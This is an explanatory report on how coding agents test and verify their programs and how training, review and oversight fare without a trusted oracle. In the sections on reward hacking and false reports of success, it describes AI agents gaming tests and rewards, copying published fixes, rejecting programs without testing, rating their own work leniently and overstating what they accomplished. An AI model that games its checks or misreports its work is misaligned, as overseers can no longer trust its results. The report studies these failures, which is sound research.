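A program can sometimes be tested without a second one, because its outputs on related inputs should often be related. Testers call this a metamorphic relation. For example, suppose a program finds the length of the shortest route between two towns, A and B. On a large map nobody knows the answer, but if all roads run both ways, a correct program must give the same length from A to B as from B to A.

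Take four towns joined by these roads:

| Road | Length |
|---|---|
| A–C | 1 |
| C–B | 5 |
| A–D | 3 |
| D–B | 1 |

The shortest route from A to B goes through D and has length 4. A faulty program always takes the shortest road from its current town to a town it hasn't visited. From A, it goes through C to B and returns 6. From B, it goes through D to A and returns 4. The two results should be equal, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the right answer.

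Not every relation catches the fault. If every road doubles in length, the shortest distance should double too. The careless program makes the same choices as before, so its answer doubles from 6 to 12 and it passes this test. Metamorphic relations are therefore only partial oracles, as Barr and colleagues note.

Weyuker warned about relations that hold automatically. For example, sin² + cos² = 1 for any angle, but testing this won't catch a wrong sine between −1 and 1 if the program computes the cosine as √(1 − sin²). If the program wrongly returns 0.65 for the sine of 42 degrees, it gets 0.760 for the cosine instead of 0.743, and the squares still add up to 1. A tester has to know how the program works, or at least that it computes the two values separately, to know whether the relation is worth testing.

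A relation can also be true under both the right and the wrong reading of a request. In the car-park example, a longer stay should never cost less, and once the free hour is over, another 60 minutes should add 2 euros. The program that correctly rounds part-hours up and the one that wrongly rounds them down both pass these two tests.

### Properties and random inputs

In property-based testing, the tester writes a property that should hold for every valid input and a generator that produces such inputs at random. Hypothesis, the main tool for Python, tries 100 inputs by default. If one violates the property, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also violates it.

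*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty sorting program. The program picks the first number in a list, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger numbers after it, and repeats this on both parts. But it drops any other numbers equal to the one it picked, so it turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. This output passes a test that checks only the order. Checking a second property, that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, including repeats, exposes the fault, but only if the test generator produces a list with a repeated number.

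To see whether agents can find such properties and inputs, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' existing tests missed all of them, and ordinary random inputs rarely triggered them. The agents had to work out from the documentation what the code should do. When told to use Hypothesis, the models found 42% to 83% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, but when told only to write a test for behaviour the existing tests didn't cover, it stopped after exposing one bug.

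Jing and colleagues selected the bugs to suit property-based testing, so these figures are weak evidence of how many ordinary bugs the method would find. But agents have also found bugs in widely used software. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had agents test ten such programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs, and the programs' maintainers had confirmed 65 of the rest and rejected 3. The others were awaiting a response.

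The documentation stated the property in 78% of these agents' tests, so the expected behaviour didn't come from the code or the agent's guess. Most of the bugs were wrong results rather than crashes. Tools that feed compilers large numbers of unusual programs reached more of the code, but they mainly looked for crashes and would have missed wrong results.

Even a documented property can be hard to observe. The scheduling program cronie reads lines of text that specify when to run a job, but it doesn't normally show how it has interpreted them. An agent's test had to push cronie past one of its limits to reveal how it had interpreted a line.

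False alarms are also common. Naziri and colleagues lightly adapted their instructions from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), which had an agent look for patterns such as round trips (encoding and then decoding something should give back the original). In that earlier project, the agent reported 984 likely bugs in Python packages. The researchers checked 50 of the more promising reports and judged 28 to be real.

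### When checking is easier than computing

For some problems, a few properties together determine whether an answer is right. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker examines one output at a time, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It must almost always accept the output if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject the output if it is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted checkers to be faster than the programs they check, so that a checker couldn't just solve the problem again by the same method.

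Shortest routes have a simple checker. Suppose a program gives a distance *d* for every town that can be reached from A, and all road lengths are positive. The distances are right exactly when:

1. *d*(A) = 0.
2. For every road of length *w* from a town *u* to a town *v*, *d*(*v*) ≤ *d*(*u*) + *w*.
3. Every town *v* except A has a road from some town *u* with *d*(*v*) = *d*(*u*) + *w*.

The second rule ensures that no distance is too long, since each road on the true shortest route can add at most its own length. The third ensures that no distance is too short, because following these roads backwards from any town traces a real route of the stated length. The careless program breaks the second rule because it puts D at a distance of 7 from A, by way of C and B, although a road of length 3 joins A and D. The checker only has to look at each road and never searches for a route.

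Random choices can make checking even faster. Multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices) *A* and *B* takes many steps. A program can check a claimed product *C* with far fewer multiplications by choosing a column *r* of random zeros and ones and testing whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. A wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent rounds. Repetition works here because each round draws new random numbers, whereas asking a language model the same question 20 times gives no such guarantee.

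Many problems have no known fast checker. If a program returns a tour of 1,000 cities as the shortest possible, it is easy to confirm that the tour visits every city, but no one knows a quick way to confirm that no shorter tour exists. In much everyday programming, the goal isn't defined precisely enough for a checker to test, as when a settings page has to do what the customer wanted.

### What a proof guarantees

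Tests and checkers deal with particular inputs, but a proof can cover every input. A programmer or agent writes a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it, and a small piece of software, the proof checker, verifies each step. If the proof passes, and the proof checker, the compiler and any stated assumptions are sound, no input that the specification covers can make the program violate it, even if whoever wrote the proof is unreliable.

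A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may be incomplete. If a specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is easy. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such an omission is easy to notice for sorting, but much harder to notice for a payroll system.

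A specification can also be complete and wrong, like the one that made every fourth year a leap year. An agent that misreads "each started hour" in the car-park request can round down in both the specification and the program, and the checker will accept the proof that they match. The program then shares its error with the specification instead of with the tests, and the proof makes people more confident in the program than they should be.

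Still, a short specification is easier for a person to review than a long program. The reviewer can also try it on a few cases with known answers, such as a stay of 150 minutes, which would reveal the mistake. The advantage shrinks when the task is complicated, because the formal specification may be nearly as long and as hard to read as the code.

Another safeguard is to have two people write formal specifications separately and then prove that the specifications agree. Knight and Leveson mention a project that did this and corrected the specifications before anyone wrote the programs. In a second project, one person wrote all the specifications in three specification languages, so they were independent only in notation. An agent that writes its specification twice has much the same problem.

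### What agents do when told to use these methods

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), the software engineer Dan Luu tested whether simply naming a testing or verification method helps an agent write a correct program. Luu had agents implement Zstd, a widely used data compression format, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the official description of the format, but no internet access and none of the tests Luu used for grading.

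Luu compared 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice about testing, and most of the others named a method or tool, such as differential testing, property-based testing or the proof checker Lean. Another just said "Make no mistakes". Four more conditions gave agents longer sets of instructions, called skills. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a very high setting, always using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and mainly measured the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

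No prompt did far better than the rest, and the prompt with no advice scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, though Luu could not distinguish its runs from those with no advice. Asking for differential testing gave the third-worst result, and asking agents to write tests before the code also did poorly.

Much of this comes from how the agents used the methods, as recorded in the session logs. In the differential-testing condition, agents did not write two complete programs to compare in any of the 160 runs. Most runs made some comparison, but agents tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies. Agents that used metamorphic testing chose sensible relations, for instance that adding a block of data the decoder should skip must not change the output. But these relations rarely involved the parts of Zstd that the agents often got wrong.

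In the fuzzing condition (random testing without stated properties), agents mostly generated meaningless bytes, which the program rejected before reaching any interesting code. Agents generated random but well-structured data in only 10 of the 160 runs, and 5 of those 10 found real bugs.

Agents did no better in the nine conditions that named formal tools. They mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic, often about a separate model instead of the Rust code, and then relied on ordinary tests. One proof assumed that three numbers lay within certain limits and then concluded the same thing. In another case, a tool found an overflow that was possible in an agent's model but not in the real program, and the agent complicated the code to prevent it.

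Some agents proved facts about the right part of the program and still wrote that part incorrectly. One step in Zstd adds 32,512 to a number made from two bytes, but many agents wrote a bitwise "or" instead of a plus sign. The two operations give the same result when the second byte is zero, but if the bytes are 0 and 1, the right answer is 32,768 and the faulty code returns 32,512. Some of these agents had used automatic solvers to prove properties of the calculation before writing the "or". Luu found only one run in 160 in which the Rust checker Kani caught a serious bug and the agent fixed it.

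These results show how one model uses a method when given little more than its name, not how well the method could work if used more skillfully. Naziri and colleagues got much better results from property-based testing with a prompt of nearly 300 lines, on finished programs with detailed documentation. Luu got similar results on a second task, an email protocol, with 40 runs per condition. But both tasks come from long public standards, and requests to coding agents are usually much vaguer.

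Luu also warns against reading much into the exact ranking. One skill seemed to do almost as well as no advice, but largely because of 16 runs that passed every test after the agent opened the skill late or not at all. In the runs where the skill actually influenced the agent, the score was below average.

The highest score went to a short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes, though its lead may be due to chance. It told agents to think about where subtle bugs were likely, list plausible misreadings, and choose inputs for which the readings would give different results. That is good advice for the car-park program too. The skill also told agents to work out risky results again from scratch, but they mostly ignored that part.

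Following the advice did not always help either. Zstd writes some data in one direction and reads it in the other, and agents often got the order wrong. In one run with Luu's skill, the agent identified this as a risk, worked out the expected behaviour separately, audited the code and wrote a test. But the test data was the same forwards and backwards, so the faulty program passed.

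## Can training make agents better judges of their own programs?

Naming a testing method in the prompt barely helped the agents in Luu's experiment. Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself, and developers already train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a set of tests grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed.

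### Why training on success need not teach checking

A common version of this method compares attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and three pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.3. Subtracting this average gives each passing attempt +0.7 and each failing one −0.3. Training uses these numbers as weights to make the model's choices in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely.

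In one of the three passing attempts, the model tested its program carefully. In another, it guessed right and checked nothing. In the third, it misread the task, but the tests were too weak to detect the error. All three count as +0.7. A failing attempt counts as −0.3 whether the model announced success or admitted that the program was probably wrong.

Checking can still raise a model's reward indirectly, when it leads to a repair that turns a failure into a pass. But a model can also raise its reward by writing better programs, without getting better at judging them.

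Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, separated the two skills on maths problems. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve problems, and another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Reference answers supplied the truth in both cases. The judging copies trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so they couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. All the copies then judged solutions by a different model:

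| Model size (parameters) | Verdicts right before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems had almost no effect on the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse, but it helped the largest model's nearly as much as training to judge did. The paper's general claim that better problem-solving doesn't bring better judgement therefore rests mainly on the results for the two smaller models.

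More surprisingly, the copies trained only to judge programs solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve them. For the largest model, the judging copy solved 38.4% and the solving copy 38.9%, but the judging copy used about a quarter as many tokens. That model did best, at 40.3%, when its training alternated between judging and solving.

Similar evidence comes from programming. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model only to write programs did not make its tests more accurate.

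### Learning from a teacher's checks

Luo and colleagues found that nearly four in ten wrong programs got past an agent's first checks. They then tried to teach checking by imitation, with a method they call Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD). A student model works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution. A stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, fix any faults and check again. If the task's official evaluator accepts the result, the session becomes training data. The student learns to imitate only the teacher's part.

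The usual alternative is to have the student copy the teacher's whole sessions. The student then sees how to check the teacher's programs, whose mistakes may differ from its own. Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks, with about 7,500 sessions per student.

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Copying whole sessions | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
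| | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, students trained with SCVD scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than untrained students and 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than students trained to copy whole sessions. In a smaller experiment with the 9-billion-parameter student, the researchers varied only who wrote the candidates that the teacher checked. The student solved 33.3% of tasks when the candidates were its own and 29.2% when they were the teacher's, though with three runs per version, some of that gap may be noise.

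It is less clear that the students got better at noticing errors, because Luo and colleagues give no detection rate after training. They report that first candidates improved by 5.5 points on average, and that the net gain from work after the first candidate rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points. These figures mean that the students corrected roughly 24% of their wrong first candidates before training and 35% after it, not counting the few correct programs they broke.

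Before training, these three students already caught about 69% of their wrong candidates but repaired only 27% of those. Even if they had caught every error, they would have fallen well short of 35% at that repair rate. Better repair therefore probably explains much of the gain, and detection may not have improved at all.

The filter on the training data doesn't select for good checks either. If the student's candidate was already correct, the session passes the filter even when the teacher barely checked it. GLM-5.2's own first checks caught only 54% of its wrong programs.

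### Training a model to write tests

Reinforcement learning can reward checks directly if the trainer can grade them. Wang, Yang and colleagues had one model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each contest problem. They used trusted tests that came with the problem to determine which programs were correct. If every correct program passed a generated test, the test earned a point for each wrong program it rejected. If any correct program failed it, the test lost a point for each wrong program it accepted.

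This rule comes from a short calculation. Let *u* be the share of generated tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every correct test and, by assumption, fails every wrong one. On an average test, its lead over a wrong program is

μ = *u*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *u*)*b*.

As the number of tests grows, choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes more reliable if μ is positive and less reliable if μ is negative. In the car-park example, the programs that round down pass two of the three correct tests and both wrong ones, so μ = 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2.

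A simpler reward, which gives one point for any test that all the correct programs pass, encourages lenient tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests under this reward, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. With the full reward, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by an average of 37.8 points for two Qwen2.5 models. The share of programs that were right on the first attempt rose by 5.3 points, and accuracy rose by 9.0 points when the model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs.

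In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a program, write tests for it, run them and revise. During training, tests earned reward only if they were valid, meaning that a reference solution passed them. The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. After training, the model used all its tests without checking them against a reference solution. Revising still raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems it solved from 36.9% in the first round to 42.4% by round 19, although training had never gone past three rounds. Because the reward for tests depended only on validity, an easy test earned as much as one that was better at exposing bugs.

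A model trained both to write programs and to judge them can also raise its reward without improving at either. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and score them in pairs, using the problems' tests as the truth. They note that the model may give every program a middling score, which is never very far off, or start writing empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong. To prevent this, they rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained the model's judgement only on pairs with at least one correct program.

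*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The coder is rewarded for passing tests, and the tester for writing valid tests that the coder fails. The tester sees the coder's program. In the studies by Konstantinou and colleagues, seeing the code made tests worse because models copied wrong answers from it. In *Code-A1*, a reference solution corrects the tests' expected answers during training, so the tester can use the code to look for weak spots. Hiding the program from the tester lowered the smallest coder's score on HumanEval+ from 72.7% to 68.7%.

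The full method barely beat training on human-written tests for the largest coder, averaging 70.7% against 70.4% over three benchmarks. The accuracy of the tests written by the coder's partner rose only from 28% to 37%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The scoring rule in *V1* trains a model to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, but it discourages the model from reporting how likely a program is to be correct. If a program has a 60% chance of being correct, a score of 0.6 gets no reward whether or not the program is correct, while a score of 1 gets the full reward 60% of the time.

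*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward for both correctness and calibration. The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that it is right. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for misstated probabilities. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that maximum is *p*². The reward therefore favors both accurate confidence and better answers. With *p* = 0.5, the average reward is 0.25 for a stated confidence of 50% and 0.09 for 90%.

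Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by always answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Something like this may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a model trained with a reward labelled only "Brier Score" had a calibration error of 0.006 on a maths test but answered only about 0.1% of the questions correctly.

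The penalty also has to be bounded, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would get an average reward of −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

In these methods, *c* comes from known answers. For a coding agent it would usually come from hidden tests, so the agent would learn to predict whether its program passes those tests. If between a tenth and a fifth of passing programs are wrong, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest, then when a perfectly trained agent states 80% confidence, its program would be correct only 64% to 72% of the time (ignoring correct programs that fail the tests).

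### Learning to satisfy the tests

Weak tests can also change which programs an agent writes. In the example with ten attempts, the misread program counted as +0.7, the same as the correct ones. If such programs are easier to write, they will pass more often, and training will make them more common. Tests of 30, 120 and 180 minutes would never discourage rounding down in the car-park task.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that training reinforces this behaviour just as it would a real solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the developers of a recent model, describes a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. Agents repeatedly obtained an already published fix instead of working one out from the bug report. The resulting patch may well be correct, but the agent gets no practice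 in finding the fault or judging a repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can't detect this behaviour because they examine the patch, not how the agent produced it.

Rewards for judging have the same weakness. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate verifier on contest programs, 85% of which were wrong. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the verifier went from using its tools 4.9 times per program to less than once. It could earn most of the reward by saying that programs were wrong without testing them.

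The revised reward gave only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and 0.75 for an input that made the program fail, as confirmed by a reference solution. A correct acceptance still earned the full reward without evidence, since no single input can prove a program correct. Under this reward, accuracy on a fresh benchmark rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

Proof checkers reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model with rewards from the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. By the end of training, the model's reward was 0.752 on the training tasks but 0.539 on others. The gap could be ordinary overfitting, so it doesn't measure cheating. But the paper warns that a model can also raise its reward by changing the problem the verifier checks.

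An agent that sets its own tests has even more freedom. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Guo and colleagues in which agents kept giving their own work near-perfect scores while their performance on sealed tests stayed low or got worse. Keeping an outside check that could reject changes improved the results for all six models.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's own judgment a limited role in its reward. The agent compares only attempts at the same task that got the same test result, and the ones it prefers earn a small bonus. The bonus can never lift a failing attempt above a passing one. This improved the results of two Qwen3 models, but any error in the tests still affects the reward.

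### Do trained judges work where answers are unknown?

When a model learns to judge programs from known answers, that skill carries over to new problems of the same kind. In the most direct experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues used their trained 4-billion-parameter tester to supply all the rewards for training a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved about as much as it did when the rewards came from the problems' own trusted tests.

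Training on one kind of task helps less on another. Luo and colleagues' student models learned to check their work on command-line tasks, where their success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, the same training changed their success rates by −2.2, +2.2 and +4.3 points. Success rates measure judgement only indirectly.

Even the bug reports had hidden tests, because researchers need tests to grade any task. Tasks with trusted answers also tend to be carefully specified. Training only on such tasks does little to teach a model that a request like "each started hour" might need a second reading, or a question to the user.

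*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without any known answers. The model writes both programs and tests, and a rule such as *CODET* or *B4* selects the programs and tests that agree best. Training rewards the selected programs, as well as tests that accept them and reject slightly altered copies. This improved a 7-billion-parameter model's programming score by up to 14.5% in relative terms, so agreement identified correct programs often enough to be useful. But when most of the programs share a misreading of the task, as when three of the five car-park programs rounded down, the method rewards that misreading and makes it more likely to recur.

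The selection rules also became less accurate during training, because they rely on fixed assumptions about how often programs and tests are right, and those rates change as the model learns. Fan and colleagues corrected the assumptions using as few as ten problems whose answers they knew. This raised the improvement from 14.5% to 21.6%, close to what training with known answers achieved.

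## What happens to oversight when no outside oracle exists?

Most of the experiments so far gave an agent one task and graded the result. In ordinary use, people keep asking for changes, and each change builds on code that the agent wrote and reported as finished, with no hidden tests to show whether that code was correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures what happens to a project under these conditions.

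### Twenty requests without feedback

The BOBA-Bench benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request comes from a stretch of development in which programmers changed the code and its tests together. A language model wrote each specification from the programmers' new tests, which the agents could not see.

The agent receives one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and works on the code it left after the previous request. When it submits, a grader runs the hidden tests for every request so far. The next request follows regardless of the result, and the agent never learns the result or that the requests form a chain.

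Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed all the hidden tests, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only about 40% did so without missing a request or breaking earlier work along the way. These figures are probably a little too low, because some of the hidden tests are faulty. A model re-examined the doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 failures (17% of the total) to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it.

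### Two success rates for single requests

According to the paper's summary, agents complete 95% of requests "taken one at a time". The results section uses a different measure, by which they complete 66% to 84% of individual requests.

The lower range comes from the chains, where a request counts as completed only if its own tests pass and the agent has fixed any earlier request that was still failing. One uncorrected mistake can make many later requests count as failures. At least one hidden test was failing after 27% of requests, but in two thirds of those cases the only failures were left over from earlier requests. The agents made a new mistake on 8.6% of requests.

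The paper gives no source for the 95%. The closest match is 94%, the models' average success rate on a single request when the project's developers had written all the code it built on. That experiment covered only points in a project that the agent could also reach with passing code of its own, so it probably included fewer hard requests.

Even if mistakes did no harm to later work, and each request had an independent 95% chance of success, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of chains would contain no failure. The drop from 95% to 51% is therefore not evidence that mistakes spread. Testing whether they do requires trying the same request on good code and on bad code.

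### Verified and unverified foundations

Cuadron and Gupta first checked whether agents write code that is hard to build on. They compared how often agents succeeded on the next request when building on the developers' code and when building on their own, with every earlier request verified in both cases. Across eleven models, using the agents' code lowered the success rate by one percentage point on average, and by less than four points for each model.

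Unverified mistakes did much more damage. After an undetected failure, five models failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a verified success. Some of this gap arises because difficult requests tend to come together. For three of the models, the researchers therefore tried the same requests on the developers' code as well:

| Model | Failures on its own faulty code | Failures on the developers' code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
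|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

The harm is clear for two of the three models. Harder requests account for about 9 points of the original 18-point gap for Fable 5 and about 9 points of the original 24-point gap for GPT-6 Astra.

One chain involved cleo, a Python library for writing command-line programs. In request 8, GPT-5.6 had to write three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function to change how Python treats it. Each had to work alone, and the code passed. Request 9 was for decorators that could be combined. The agent had no memory of request 8. It saw in the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, ran 41 related tests, which all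 passed, and reported the work complete. The combined form worked, but two of the decorators no longer worked alone.

In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure broke something that had worked before, usually the agent's own work on an earlier request. BOBA-Bench makes such breakages more likely because the tests for earlier requests never enter the project. Most projects would keep the tests for request 8, so an agent that broke that work during request 9 would see them fail. When the researchers left earlier tests in place in a separate comparison, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data.

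### Passing tests and second opinions

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but new mistakes were almost as common after a passing run (8.3% of submissions) as across all submissions (8.6%). Testing may still have helped earlier, since these figures exclude errors that the agent found and fixed. In a separate sample of 300 failed requests, at least 43 agents had seen, in their own test output, a test that the grader later marked as failed. That test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

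The researchers then tried the obvious remedy of having another agent review the work. Each of the ten models contributed 109 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed every implementation without knowing which model wrote it, and they could run the code and write tests. The table shows results for five of the reviewers.

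| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

Seven reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Overall, the reviewers' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

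The wrong code in this experiment was unusually hard to fault because its authors had already checked it and submitted it as finished. The sample therefore leaves out every error that an author caught, and the results measure what a second check adds to the first. Some of the wrong implementations also broke only behaviour from an earlier request, as in cleo, which the specification under review may not have mentioned. This may be one reason Opus 5.5 did better in the study by Shen and colleagues, where it accepted 45% of wrong patches at high effort.

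Still, reviewers normally get agents' finished work. Suppose 8.6% of submissions contain a new mistake and Opus 5.5 reviews every submission. Then 7.3% of the submissions it accepts are still wrong, and nearly four in five of its objections are to correct code. If GPT-6 Astra is the reviewer instead, it rejects more than half of all submissions, and 8.4% of those it accepts are wrong.

Models reviewed their own code more leniently than other models' code. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer correct implementations when the code was their own. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. A likely explanation is that a model interprets the request the same way when reviewing the code as when writing it, so it judges its own choices to be correct.

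### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a minimal outside check helps. After each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with no reason given, and had one chance to fix the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and was too small to be statistically clear for the three GPT models. The repairs also broke things that had worked, raising the share of chains with at least one such break by 3 to 9 points.

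In one passage, the paper puts the share of mistakes that agents repaired at a tenth to a third, and in another at a third to a half. The detailed results come from several experiments that differ in what the agent remembered and what the researchers counted:

| What the agent learned | Where it made the repair | What the researchers counted | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fresh conversation, ten models | Newly failing tests | 8–30% |
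| "Verification failed" | Fresh conversation, ten models | Newly failing tests | 28–60% |
| "Verification failed" | Same conversation, five models | Failed requests | 29–45% |
| "Verification failed" | Fresh conversation, two models | Failed requests, old and new | 13–17% |
| Names of the failing tests | Same conversation, two models | Failed requests | 46–47% |
| Names of the failing tests | Fresh conversation, six models | Failed requests, old and new | 27–45% |

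The lowest rate with a message, 13–17%, includes old failures that earlier repair attempts had not fixed. Naming the failing tests helped considerably. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round with the names worked about as well as three rounds with the bare message. After a successful repair, agents handled the next request about as well as they did on code that had never been wrong, though the mistakes they repaired were probably the milder ones.

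The message does not have to be perfectly reliable. For two GPT models, randomly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the gain.

This experiment doesn't solve the problem of the missing oracle, because the message came from the hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that anyone who runs the program could send it, and they advise users to try each feature before asking for the next. Trying each feature would catch a page that doesn't load, but few people would have noticed that two decorators in cleo no longer worked on their own.

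### How people review agents' work

In practice, the developers who approve changes are usually responsible for sending that message. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that review is a problem.

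In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. However, 58% said reviewers understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% said reviewers mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests. About three quarters said a person always or usually confirms the problems that an AI reviewer reports. This removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch wrong code that the AI reviewer accepts, and in BOBA-Bench most reviewers accepted nearly all the wrong code.

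Review records from public projects show much less human involvement. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents had opened in popular repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and 16% had a recorded review that included a person. The true share reviewed by people is probably higher, since maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where agents act as both author and reviewer, though a person may also be involved in those cases.

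*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research showing that when people do take part, they often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. Guiding the agent may produce a better program, but it is a weaker check because the person mostly reacts to what the agent presents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer attention or more faults to discuss.

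### False reports of success

Reviewers with little time tend to rely on the agent's own account of its work, which is often inaccurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also studied 339 such claims that users had challenged and the agents had then withdrawn. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that they would now exist in time. But the code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The user found that the fix had failed by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

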